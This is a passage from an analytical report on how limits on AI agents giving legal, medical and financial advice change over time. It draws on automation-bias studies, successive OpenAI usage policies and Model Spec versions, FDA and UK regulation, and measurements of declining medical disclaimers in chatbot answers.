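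Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found that physicians were less likely to reject an AI system's wrong answer when a citation seemed to support it. Forty-six physicians answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then with an AI system that cited its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physician had been right and the system was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, but the difference is large. Similarly, a broker may well question an estimate less if it comes with three recent sales listed underneath.

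Other studies found much less deference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and West Point cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence of deference was weakest for experts doing tasks from their own jobs. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, detected no difference between the notes of physicians with and without the chatbot's help.

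The laboratory experiments cover short runs of cases, but the theory is about a reviewer who has spent months with an agent that is nearly always right. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research suggesting that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems. People catch more failures when a system fails more often, though still fewer than when they do the task by hand. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) warns that the high accuracy of medical models can make their remaining errors easier to miss.

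Checking less may also be sensible. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models in which people monitor a system according to the expected value of looking and the effort it takes. If a check takes five minutes and 2% of estimates are wrong, the broker spends a little over four hours for each error she finds. If only 0.2% are wrong, she spends about 42 hours. Unlike a complacent reviewer, one who weighs effort against value will check harder when a mistake would be expensive.

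A firm can test for automation bias by planting known errors among the agent's drafts. If reviewers catch as many after a year as in the first week, the theory doesn't hold there. The bias can also be reduced. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of 72 physicians in which giving them a traffic-light rating for each case and information about the model's general accuracy raised diagnostic scores by 7.6 percentage points.

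### Refusals that cost customers

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how a refusal affects whether users send another message, using the fact that a language model may refuse one prompt and answer a nearly identical one, more or less by chance. For seven of the 13 combinations of model and chat log with enough data, a refusal cut the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. A moderation tool had rated the prompts in the analysis as at least slightly risky, so the effect of declining to value a house may be quite different.

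Users also seem to prefer a false answer to a refusal. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a mix of correct answers, false answers and refusals. Participants recognised the false answers as less accurate but were still more satisfied with them than with refusals. Explaining a refusal helped only when refusals were infrequent. Refusals also did not lead participants to consider the system's other answers more accurate.

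The effect on a firm's limit may be subtle. In the experiments in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), direct refusals drew the worst reactions and partial compliance drew the mildest. A firm that wants fewer annoyed customers can therefore keep its limit but let the agent give general hints, like the one about sellers with a deadline.

Competition adds to the pressure to expand an agent's role. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher interviewed in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, thinks that dropping medical disclaimers makes people worry less about false advice and so increases usage. Anthropic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that its usage policy requires a qualified professional to review AI-assisted diagnosis and patient care. That is some evidence against the theory, but a written policy does little to reduce usage if users never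 notice it. It would be stronger evidence against the theory if firms with many rivals kept their agents' actual refusals in place for as long as firms with few.

### Small steps and impatient users

Davies (2026), in *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill*, imagines a business owner who asks whether a late shipment lets her cancel a supply contract. A chatbot might point her to the relevant paragraph, but a lawyer would also ask how she responded to the supplier when she learned the goods would be late. A developer could move an agent from the first role toward the second through small updates. One version quotes the paragraph, the next highlights the words that matter, and a later one asks for the delivery date and reports that the deadline has passed. By then the agent is interpreting the contract, but it is hard to say which update made it start.

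This is a slippery slope argument. Fumagalli (2020) notes in *Slipping on slippery slope arguments* that critics often dismiss such arguments as empirically ill-founded and logically fallacious. Small steps that could lead to advice may never do so, so the argument has to explain why nobody stops. A plausible reason is that developers compare each version with the previous one and not with the original limit. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) add in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* that current practice buries decisions about what to delegate inside prompts, tool definitions and runtime rules. Someone who edits a prompt may therefore think they are only changing the wording when the director would consider the change a new duty. A version history that showed one large jump rather than a series of small steps would be evidence against this explanation.

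Users also push against the limit. In a survey that Davies cites, nearly one in four American adults had used AI to answer a legal question. Lack of access to a professional doesn't fully explain such use, because people who have lawyers and doctors consult chatbots too. Hilborne (2026), in *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support*, reports that clients use chatbots to check their lawyers' work. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that people use them both to diagnose themselves and to learn more about what a doctor told them. In a British survey by the price-comparison service Uswitch, covered in Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), the advantages people saw in a chatbot over a qualified professional included faster answers (43%) and lower cost (41%).

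Unmet need has to include delay, since someone who has a lawyer may still have nobody to ask on a Friday evening. But demand weakens a limit only when users rephrase their questions until the agent answers, or when the firm responds to their complaints by loosening the agent's instructions.

### How less review can look like improvement

A firm can also reduce review for a reason that seems sound. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases a quarter with a constant error rate of 2%, and reviewers correct every error they find before the answer goes out. The firm reviews every case in the first quarter, a random 10% in the second and a random 1% in the third.

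| Share reviewed | Cases checked | Errors found, on average | Wrong answers sent to clients, on average | Chance of finding no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 20 | 0 | Almost zero |
| 10% | 100 | 2 | 18 | 13% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.2 | 19.8 | 82% |

As the firm cuts review, the number of errors in its log falls from about 20 to two and then probably to none, while the number of wrong answers that reach clients rises from zero to about 20. If the firm takes a cleaner log as a reason to review less, each cut makes the log cleaner and so helps to justify the next cut. A director who also takes the log as a reason to let the agent interpret leases will have widened the agent's role even though the agent has not improved.

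The mistake is to count errors without dividing by the number of cases checked. Two errors in 100 checks is a 2% error rate, although a sample that small is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%. If *n* random checks find no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* for large samples. Ten clean checks therefore rule out only rates above about 26%. The firm would need 149 clean checks to show that the rate is below 2%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

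The example assumes that errors occur independently and that reviewers recognise every error they see. In practice reviewers miss some, so the estimate is too low. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch can be used to correct it, if the planted errors resemble the real ones. If reviewers catch 40% of the planted errors and report eight real ones in 1,000 cases, the true number is probably nearer 20.

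An average can also hide where the errors are. All 20 errors might come from 50 questions about leases, an error rate of 40% on leases and zero on everything else. A random sample of 100 cases would include only about five of those questions, so a firm that plans to expand the agent's work on leases should sample lease questions separately.

Tracking outcomes can reveal errors in price estimates without relying on reviewers, but it doesn't work for advice to accept an offer. As reviewers check a smaller sample, errors in advice are therefore more likely to go unnoticed than errors in price estimates.

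### The case for staged expansion

A limit on an untested agent is a guess, because nobody knows yet how often the agent will be wrong. When the agency installed its assistant, the director sensibly chose a limit strict enough to keep even a poor assistant from doing much harm. If the assistant turns out to be good, it still has to turn clients away at midnight and leave work to the broker, but the limit prevents little harm. Loosening the limit is then no more suspicious than letting a trainee work alone after a good year. Factories likewise inspect fewer items from a supplier after a run of good batches. On this view, a limit that never changed would suggest a faulty process.

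Evidence from medicine gives this view some support. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors using AI made better diagnoses than those using conventional resources, but did not clearly do better than the AI alone. Mandatory human review might therefore slow decisions without making them more accurate, although someone would still have to answer for the result. Restricting technology hastily can also do harm. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the larger danger lies in how people respond to new technology, because hurried rules can make law less durable and less general.

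Advocates of staged expansion do not want an agent's scope to grow automatically with its ability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes five levels of permitted autonomy, from an agent that performs single tasks on request to one that acts alone within policies set by people. A very capable agent can stay at the lowest level until somebody raises it. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), authority grows when new evidence supports it and shrinks when the evidence deteriorates or no longer applies, always below a ceiling declared by the agent's principal. An agent can lose authority without changing, for example if a new tenancy law makes last year's tests of its lease answers irrelevant. Utah widens scope in stages in its prescribing pilots.

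The dispute is therefore mostly about whether an agent's scope follows the evidence in practice. If it did, the scope would sometimes narrow. A firm that gives its agent more duties after good quarters and doesn't remove them after bad ones is not following the process that this theory justifies.

### A four-part test

Koops's complaint is that nobody acknowledged or debated the change, and the defence of staged expansion depends on evidence that can move a limit in both directions. Together they yield four questions to ask about any widening of an agent's scope:

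1. **Was there a decision?** Someone must have recognised the change as a change of scope. Arora and colleagues propose a written delegation policy that sets out the agent's authority in tiers, so that an edit to a prompt cannot quietly move it up one.
2. **What was the evidence?** It should include the number of cases checked, how the firm chose them, and the result that would have led it to refuse.
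3. **Who decided?** The answer should be a named person or body with authority over the limit. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) rules out the agent itself, which operates within the policy and does not write it.
4. **Is there a way back?** *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which is concerned with powers to trace who is behind an agent, recommends independent oversight, periodic review, public reporting and permissions that expire unless someone renews them.

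If the answer to the first question is no, the change is erosion. The other answers show how well supported a decision was. The director who extended the agent to leases after ten checks found no errors made the decision under her own name and can reverse it, but her evidence could not rule out an error rate of 25%. If a supplier replaces the model with one that gives advice more readily, nobody at the agency has decided to change the limit, even though the supplier decided to change its product. The limit remains eroded until someone at the agency tests the new model and either approves the wider role or restores the earlier one.

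## What successive versions of the same rules show

AI developers, regulators and legislatures publish their rules, so anyone can compare two dated versions and see which clauses changed. An estate agency that widens its AI assistant's role seldom publishes both the old and new instructions. A change can loosen a limit, tighten it, or apply it to different people or acts, and a single rewrite often does all three in different clauses.

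### OpenAI's usage policies, 2021 to 2024

Any firm that builds an assistant on an OpenAI model agrees to OpenAI's usage policies. At first the company relied heavily on checks before launch. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which goes back to February 2021, mentions case-by-case requirements in March 2021 and a process called App Review a year later. On 25 October 2022 OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval, as long as they had submitted their application and complied with the policies. On 9 November, three weeks before ChatGPT came out, it also dropped registration and said it would look for violations with a mix of automated and manual monitoring.

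These two steps loosened OpenAI's oversight without changing what a chatbot was allowed to say. Before them, a reviewer could have asked the estate agency what its assistant would do when a seller wanted a valuation. OpenAI would now learn of a problem only after the assistant was live, when sellers might already have relied on its figures. The changelog describes the October step as part of a move to an "outcomes-based approach" but gives no further reason. Checking every application by hand would have become harder as the number of developers grew.

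The rules on content then became more specific. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023), dated 15 February, contained separate bans for law, finance and health. The policies prohibited the unauthorised practice of law, as well as tailored legal or financial advice that a qualified person had not reviewed. The health clause had no exception for review. It prohibited telling someone that they had or did not have a certain condition, or how to treat one, so on a literal reading it applied even if a doctor had approved the advice. Consumer products in all three fields also had to carry a disclaimer about the use of AI and its limitations.

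In January 2024 OpenAI divided the policies into three lists, according to Open Terms Archive's *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (2024). OpenAI also barred GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users can build and share, from its new store if they were aimed at "performing regulated activities". Before October 2025, and probably in this reorganisation, a single clause replaced the three bans. The clause, quoted in Roth's *No, ChatGPT hasn’t added a ban on giving legal and health advice*, prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice "without review by a qualified professional" and without disclosure that AI had helped. This loosened the limit on health, because a clinician's review now made tailored advice acceptable.

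### The rewrites of October 2025 and November 2026

On 29 October 2025, OpenAI merged its lists into one policy and rewrote the advice clause (*Usage policies*, 2025). It changed the clause again in the version that took effect on 20 November 2026.

| Clause and date | Earlier wording | Later wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of advice, 2025 | Tailored legal, medical or financial advice | Tailored advice that requires a licence | Moved |
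| Professional's part, 2025 | Review by a qualified professional | "Appropriate involvement" by a licensed professional | Stricter about who, looser about what they do |
| Disclosure, 2025 | Disclose the use of AI and its limitations | No such duty in the clause | Loosened |
| Who is covered, 2026 | Anyone providing the advice | Anyone building or offering an AI tool that gives it to others | Loosened for ordinary users |
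| Credentials, 2026 | No specific rule | No stating or implying that the AI holds them | Tightened |
| Human review, 2026 | High-stakes decisions | High-stakes actions, including decisions, transactions and submissions | Tightened |

Tying the clause to licences extended it to professions such as architecture, but also made it depend on local law. In England, anyone may write wills for a living, so a company there could arguably build a will-writing assistant without a lawyer. A company could not do so in an American state that treats will-writing as legal practice. The clause no longer names financial advice, though most countries require a licence for investment advice.

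The change from "review" to "involvement" matters more. The earlier wording required a professional to look at the advice, but under the later wording a lawyer might help design a questionnaire and never see what the program tells any client. The later wording leaves open whether that is "appropriate", and PPC Land's *Reports of ChatGPT financial advice ban prove unfounded* points out that users also don't know how to document compliance.

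The 2026 wording settles a different question, whether the rule covers people who ask for advice on their own affairs. Under the 2025 clause, it was unclear whether the tenant who asks ChatGPT if her lease allows a dog was using it for the "provision of tailored advice". David McSweeney, a search consultant quoted by PPC Land, read that clause as covering only people who pass ChatGPT's advice on to others. Lawyers interviewed by Bloomberg Government were less sure that users were safe. Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen thought OpenAI meant to shift as much responsibility to the user as it could. Oliver Roberts, the critic of New York's chatbot bill, suggested that if a user accused OpenAI of malpractice, the company could sue her for breaking its terms.

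That threat is much weaker now that the clause covers only "building or offering AI tools" that advise others. The tenant does neither, but the estate agency with an assistant on its website offers such a tool, so it still needs a licensed professional for any tailored advice that requires a licence. OpenAI also offers the public a tool that gives tailored advice, but the policies bind its customers, not the company.

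The ban on claiming credentials resembles the rules on claims in Nevada and in New York's amended bill. The agency may not introduce its assistant as a licensed broker, even if a licensed broker checks every answer.

The new rule on human review matters most for agents that carry out tasks. Suppose the seller decides to accept the $390,000 offer, and the agent fills in the acceptance form and sends it to the buyer. The agency could have argued that this met the 2025 wording because a person made the decision. The 2026 wording also covers submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's interests in areas such as housing, so a person should review the form too. If the agent has entered $309,000, that review would catch the error. But OpenAI doesn't specify who must review an action, how closely, or whether they must do so before the agent acts. Four days before the rule took effect,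 OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* announced agents that operate healthcare software for clinicians. A rule limited to decisions would have fitted such products badly, which may be why OpenAI changed the wording.

The 2026 version also brought back advance approval for a few customers. Platforms that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models now need it, as do law-enforcement users; national-security and intelligence users already did. An ordinary business that builds a model into its own application does not need approval. OpenAI may also exempt individual partners from some of its restrictions, on conditions that apply only to them. The policy's example concerns national security, but a similar exemption for advice would widen what one firm may do without changing the public text.

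OpenAI almost certainly introduced the latest advice wording with its October 2026 update. The changelog has no entry between 29 October 2025 and 21 October 2026, and ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from a service that tracks companies' terms, found no material change in July. Neither the changelog nor OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) mentions the new wording. Both list the new approval requirements and clarifications on training other models, teenagers and high-stakes uses. A customer who read only these summaries would not have learned that the advice rule now covered different people. OpenAI published the new text openly but gave no reasons for it, so the change meets only part of the definition of an authorised expansion.

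### A rule that changed without the model

On 3 November 2025 several news outlets reported that ChatGPT would no longer give legal, medical or financial advice. According to PPC Land, the story came from a single report by Nexta, which had noticed the clause in the new policy. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, replied on X, "Model behavior remains unchanged", and added that the clause was not a new change to the terms. Tom's Guide reproduces his post in *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*.

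He was right that the restriction was old, but its wording had changed. McSweeney produced screenshots from March 2025 that already showed a limit on unreviewed advice. That earlier clause required review and disclosure, so PPC Land was wrong to call the two versions identical. OpenAI had restricted unreviewed legal advice since at least February 2023, which weakens Nippon Life's claim, in its suit over Graciela Dela Torre's court filings, that the terms had no limit on legal help before October 2025. However, a ban on "offering" advice may never have applied to Dela Torre, who wanted it for herself.

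Reporters inferred from the changed policy text that the chatbot's behavior had changed, but it apparently had not. Singhal's statement comes from the company that makes the product, but it is consistent with the contracts ChatGPT still drafted. Some Reddit users reported refusals, while others asked similar questions and got their usual answers. Refusals vary by chance, so scattered reports like these can't show a change.

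Models have also changed in ways that no rewrite of the usage policies called for. Escher and colleagues found that newer models gave legal advice more often, and disclaimers have become rarer. Comparing documents can establish what OpenAI permits its customers to do, when it said so, and whom it may hold responsible, but learning how an agent behaves requires testing it or measuring its answers.

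### Regulated advice in the Model Spec

OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. It affects their behaviour more directly than the usage policies do, because OpenAI trains models on its principles. Under the first version, from May 2024, models were to give people information on legal, medical and financial matters without giving regulated advice, make their limitations clear, and suggest a professional where appropriate. Neither developers nor users could remove these disclaimers.

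The next major version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) of 12 February, made this a default that a developer could switch off. It assigned each instruction a level of authority. "Platform" rules bound everyone, while developers could explicitly override developer-level defaults and users could override user-level ones. The analysis *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Provide information without giving regulated advice" as a developer-level rule.

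The change loosened the limit for developers but not for the public. A company that builds a research tool for hospital pharmacists can tell the model to give doses plainly and leave out the suggestion to see a doctor. A patient who types the same instruction into ChatGPT should not get the same result. The estate agency could override the default so that its assistant advises sellers on offers, but it would still have to comply with the usage policies and licensing law. Someone who read only the Model Spec would overestimate what the agency may do.

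OpenAI says it gives developers this latitude because those who "impose overly restrictive rules on end users will be less competitive". Competition is a sensible safeguard for most rules, but it has the opposite effect for reserved judgements because it rewards the developer who switches the default off.

A later edition, dated 27 October 2025 and also published as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), split the platform level of authority in two. "Root" rules are fixed, while "system" rules let OpenAI vary a model's behaviour by product or by the user's age. Developers kept their power over developer-level defaults. In December OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, announced in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). The Latvian news site nra.lv's *Noteikti mākslīgā intelekta jaunie noteikumi* (2026) reported on an updated edition in November 2026. It describes requirements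 for models to admit their limitations, state when they are very uncertain, and not change their view of the facts to please the user. These requirements would affect how a model answers a question about a lease more than whether it may answer.

Both 2025 editions say that OpenAI's production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Even a document written to direct a model's behaviour therefore only states what its developer intends.

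### American guidance on medical software

A contract's wording is up to the company, but a regulator has to work within a statute. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some software that helps clinicians make decisions out of the legal definition of a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, and many of them need its clearance or approval before sale. A software function escapes if it meets all four of these criteria:

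1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic device.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

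A program that reads X-rays fails the first criterion even if its advice is modest. A chatbot that tells patients which drug to take fails the third, because patients are not health care professionals. The fourth criterion applies to software the idea that an accountable person must have had a real chance to check the work.

In its September 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the third criterion narrowly. Software could offer a clinician a list of options, even a ranked one, but it was a device if it gave a single specific diagnosis or treatment, a score for a patient's risk of a particular disease, or advice on an urgent decision. The agency gave automation bias as a reason. Physicians are more likely to accept a suggestion when it is the only one they see, and those in a hurry have little time to check it for mistakes.

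This tightened the FDA's 2019 draft policy, which had put more weight on how serious the patient's condition was. In 2023 an industry group, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, petitioned the agency to withdraw the guidance, arguing that the FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote.

In January 2026 the FDA loosened its policy, while Illinois and other states were adding restrictions on AI in therapy. Under the new guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements against software that recommends a single option, if only that option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This is enforcement discretion, so the requirements still formally apply.

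Levothyroxine is the standard treatment for an underactive thyroid. In 2022, the FDA considered a program that recommended only levothyroxine a device it might act against, but a program that added two inferior alternatives could escape regulation. Since January 2026, the developer has been able to leave the alternatives out. For type 2 diabetes, where several drugs may suit the same patient, the FDA might still act against a program that names only one.

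The FDA still reads the plural "recommendations" in the act to mean that a program giving only one falls outside the exemption. If it had decided that one was enough, the software would not have been a device, and the FDA would have had no power over it if patients came to harm. The agency probably chose enforcement discretion because it removes most of the burden while keeping that power.

This approach gives companies less security because their product is still legally a device that has not gone through the usual process, and a later commissioner could withdraw the policy without asking Congress. Hospital lawyers may also notice this risk. Judged by how easily it can be reversed, however, the expansion is well designed.

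The case for loosening the 2022 policy is strongest where it produced silly results. Adding a poor option to a list doesn't make a physician think harder, and someone may choose that option. Preparing an FDA submission takes time and money that a small developer may not have, and meanwhile physicians go without a tool that might have prevented mistakes. The fourth criterion still applies, so the physician must still be able to see why the program recommends levothyroxine.

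The mammogram experiment suggests that people who can check a recommendation don't always do so. If Chanda and colleagues' finding about citations holds more widely, showing the basis for a bad recommendation can make it more persuasive, and the fourth criterion protects patients less than Congress assumed.

Automation bias does not by itself show that the software does harm. Let *s* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *b* the share of wrong ones that physicians accept, and *r* the share of right ones that they reject in favour of something worse. If physicians who reject a wrong recommendation always choose correctly, the share of patients who get the wrong treatment is

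*E* = *sb* + (1 − *s*)*r*

Suppose that physicians err in 8% of cases when working alone, and that when they use a program, they accept 70% of its wrong recommendations and reject 1% of its right ones. If the program is wrong 3% of the time, their error rate falls to about 3.1%, despite strong automation bias. The benefit disappears if the program is wrong about 10% of the time. The program's accuracy therefore matters at least as much as the physician's vigilance, but the FDA's enforcement discretion lets a developer sell the program without first proving its accuracy to the agency.

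Another difficulty is who decides that only one option is appropriate. For an underactive thyroid, published guidelines specify the treatment and a physician can look them up, so the discretion is easy to defend. For a patient with four illnesses and nine prescriptions, the program itself may have ruled out every alternative. The discretion is then hard to defend, because the developer would be relying on the program's own conclusion to show that the program needs no review.

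### Automated decisions in the United Kingdom

British data-protection law used to prohibit most important decisions made without human involvement. Article 22 of the UK's General Data Protection Regulation gave people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it had legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions were decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

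The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since February 2026. A clause-by-clause comparison gives a mixed result:

- **The starting point loosened.** An organisation may now take significant decisions automatically on most of the legal grounds for using personal data, without having to fit one of the three exceptions.
- **The limit on sensitive data stayed close to the old one.** Decisions based on information such as health, ethnicity or religion still need explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis together with a substantial public interest.
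- **The safeguards became a general condition.** The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
- **The act defined the human part.** A decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Ministers can specify in regulations what does and does not qualify.

Suppose a letting agency's software scores applicants for a flat and rejects anyone below 60. Under the old article, the agency had to show that the automated rejection was necessary for a contract or get the applicant's explicit consent. Now it can usually reject an applicant automatically if it tells her the decision was automated and has a person reconsider the case when she objects. If the score uses her medical history, the stricter rule applies.

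For ordinary data, the reform moved human review from before the decision to after it, and made it depend on a request. Most applicants will never ask. This saves the agency a lot of work and gives quick answers to people with simple cases. But an applicant who has to move within a week may have taken another flat, or have nowhere to live, by the time someone looks at her file. Reviewing only contested cases also gives the agency a poor estimate of its error rate, because it leaves out people who were wrongly rejected but didn't ask for a review.

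The British definition of meaningful human involvement is stricter than many workplace rules. An employee who clicks "confirm" on 300 rejections in an hour has not been meaningfully involved, so those decisions count as automated and the safeguards apply. The Illinois therapy act could use a similar test for the therapist's review. How strict the British definition is in practice will also depend on regulators, the courts and any regulations that ministers make.

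### "Targeted support" for savers

British financial regulation long separated guidance from regulated advice. Almost anyone could give guidance, which set out facts and options. A personal recommendation about an investment was regulated advice, and the adviser had to learn the client's circumstances and show that the recommendation suited them. These checks make advice expensive. In a 2024 survey by the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), only about 9% of adults had received regulated advice in the previous year. Firms that could see customers making obvious mistakes often said nothing because they feared giving regulated advice by accident.

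Since April 2026, firms with the FCA's permission have been able to offer "targeted support", which lies between the two. The firm defines a group of customers who share a few characteristics and a common need, then prepares a suggestion that it can reasonably expect to leave people in that group better off. When a customer fits the group, the firm may offer her that suggestion, but must make clear that it is not advice based on her full circumstances.

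For example, a pension provider might define a group of customers who are over 60 and withdraw more than 8% of their savings each year, and suggest that they withdraw less. Before the reform, it could explain that high withdrawals may exhaust a pension, but suggesting a lower rate to a particular customer risked counting as advice. The reform lets it make the suggestion without asking about the customer's health, home or spouse's income, so the suggestion may be wrong for someone who has, say, a second pension starting next year.

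This loosened the limit on what authorised firms may say, but firms still need a licence. Targeted support is itself a regulated activity, so a company without permission can't offer it through a chatbot on its website. The FCA and the Treasury had consulted on the boundary since 2023, published their reasons and set conduct rules, so the change is a much clearer case of authorised expansion than OpenAI's new advice clause. Whether savers end up better off can only be judged from their later finances.

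The rules apply to people and software alike, but they particularly suit AI agents that ask a few fixed questions, place the customer in a group and display the suggestion approved for that group, because such agents cannot easily stray into personal advice. A language model that converses freely can easily do so, for example if a customer mentions her second pension and it replies, "In that case you could keep withdrawing at the present rate until it starts." That reply tailors the recommendation to her, so the firm needs permission to give full advice. The reply may well be better than the approved suggestion, but without that permission the firm would have to make the agent ignore what she said or pass her to an adviser.

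## What measurements of deployed systems and their users show

Published rules can't show how agents behave in practice. Large datasets now exist on the warnings models attach to medical answers, how closely users supervise agents, and how often people ask for advice. Hardly any cover an agent with a written limit on professional judgement, so they provide only indirect evidence about such limits.

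### Medical disclaimers, 2022 to 2025

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou tested models that five companies released between 2022 and 2025. They compiled 500 questions that patients commonly type into search engines, 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, drug safety, mental health and test results. They also gathered 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 images of skin conditions, and asked questions such as "What does my mammogram mean?" Each model received every item three times. The paper lists 17 models that answered the written questions, but MIT Technology Review's *AI companies stop issuing medical disclaimers* (2025) counted 15 models in all, and Morton's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* counted 18.

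An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if it explicitly said the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice, so telling the user to see a doctor did not count.

By this definition, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model included, gave a disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers to the written questions. The share was 12.4% for models released in 2023, 7.5% for those released in 2024 and 0.97% for those released in 2025. The researchers ran every test between February and April 2025, so the figures compare generations of models and don't record what users saw at the time.

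| Company | Earlier model, written questions (%) | 2025 model, written questions (%) | 2025 model, mammograms (%) | 2025 model, chest X-rays (%) | 2025 model, skin images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 26.3 | GPT-4.5: 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | Grok Beta: 6 | Grok 3: 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash: 57.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 2.1 | 26.9 | 68.8 | 26.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus: 7.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 |

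The fifth company, DeepSeek, had no 2025 model in the test. The yearly averages also make the decline look steadier than it was. If the nine models from 2024 count equally, Gemini 1.5 Flash alone accounts for 6.4 percentage points of that year's 7.5% average. Without it the average would be about 1.3%, so most companies had largely dropped the disclaimer a year earlier than it appears from the trend.

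Sharma and colleagues report that the rate of disclaimers on images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. But the rates they give for the four 2025 models average about 10.4%, which would be a fall of roughly half. The average is that high because Gemini 2.0 Flash still attached a disclaimer to most of its answers about chest X-rays. The other three companies had almost abandoned disclaimers on images.

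Disclaimer rates varied widely by type of question. Across all years, disclaimers were most common in answers about symptoms and treatment (14.1%) and mental health (12.6%). They were less common for test results (5.2%) and emergencies (4.8%), and rarest for drug safety and interactions (2.5%), where a wrong answer can do harm within hours. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model that added disclaimers to 80.7% of its mental-health answers, added them to only 0.3% of its answers about drugs.

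Models added disclaimers to their answers about medical images more often when the risk was higher. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, added one for 34% of all mammograms but 52% of those in the category most suggestive of cancer.

Models that read images more accurately included fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64 across all images and −0.70 for mammograms. The correlation was weaker for skin images and chest X-rays, where it could be due to chance. Newer models tend to be more accurate and to include fewer disclaimers, so release dates alone might explain the correlation. Because the correlation is across models, it is not evidence that a given model omits the disclaimer when its reading is right.

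The best-dated change is in GPT-4o, whose disclaimer rate on mammograms fell from 11.7% in the May 2024 version to 1.7% in August and zero in November. Under OpenAI's first Model Spec, which applied throughout those months, models were supposed to make their limitations clear when they gave medical information. The practice seems to have changed while the written rule stayed the same. This looks like erosion, although somebody at OpenAI may have made a decision that the company never published. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which design changes caused the decline, because the companies don't disclose them.

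Sharma and colleagues did not count refusals, so models may have refused as often as ever while disclaimers fell from 26% to 1%. A model can give a diagnosis with a disclaimer ("I'm not a doctor, but this looks like a harmless cyst") or refuse without one ("Please ask the radiologist who read your scan"). But if a model used to reply "As an AI, I am not qualified to interpret X-rays" and now interprets them, the missing disclaimer does reflect a wider role. Escher and colleagues' finding that newer models gave legal advice more often is better evidence of a wider role, because they assessed the advice itself.

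### Later studies of disclaimers and referrals

Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, appear to have found the opposite. They sent 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers advised consulting a professional. More urgent cases got more urgent advice. But they recorded only the strongest statement in each answer and ranked referrals above disclaimers, so an answer that told the patient to see a GP scored the same whether or not it also said that the model was not a doctor. Both studies can be right if models kept sending people to doctors but stopped saying that they weren't doctors.

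*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, counted referrals and disclaimers separately. It collected 35,055 answers from 41 models about 19 mental-health cases, each written as if by a clinician, by a relative or by the person affected. It reports that 85% of the answers recommended a professional and 11% included a disclaimer. The 85% is probably too high, because in a sample that people also checked, the model that classified the answers found referrals in 85% and people found them in 74%.

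Twenty-one of the models included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers, but Qwen 3.5 Plus still included one in 91%. When the patient was asking, Gemini 2.5 Flash included one in 31% of answers and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 1%, while Grok 4.6 still did in 40%. Flathers and colleagues saw no clear pattern across model generations.

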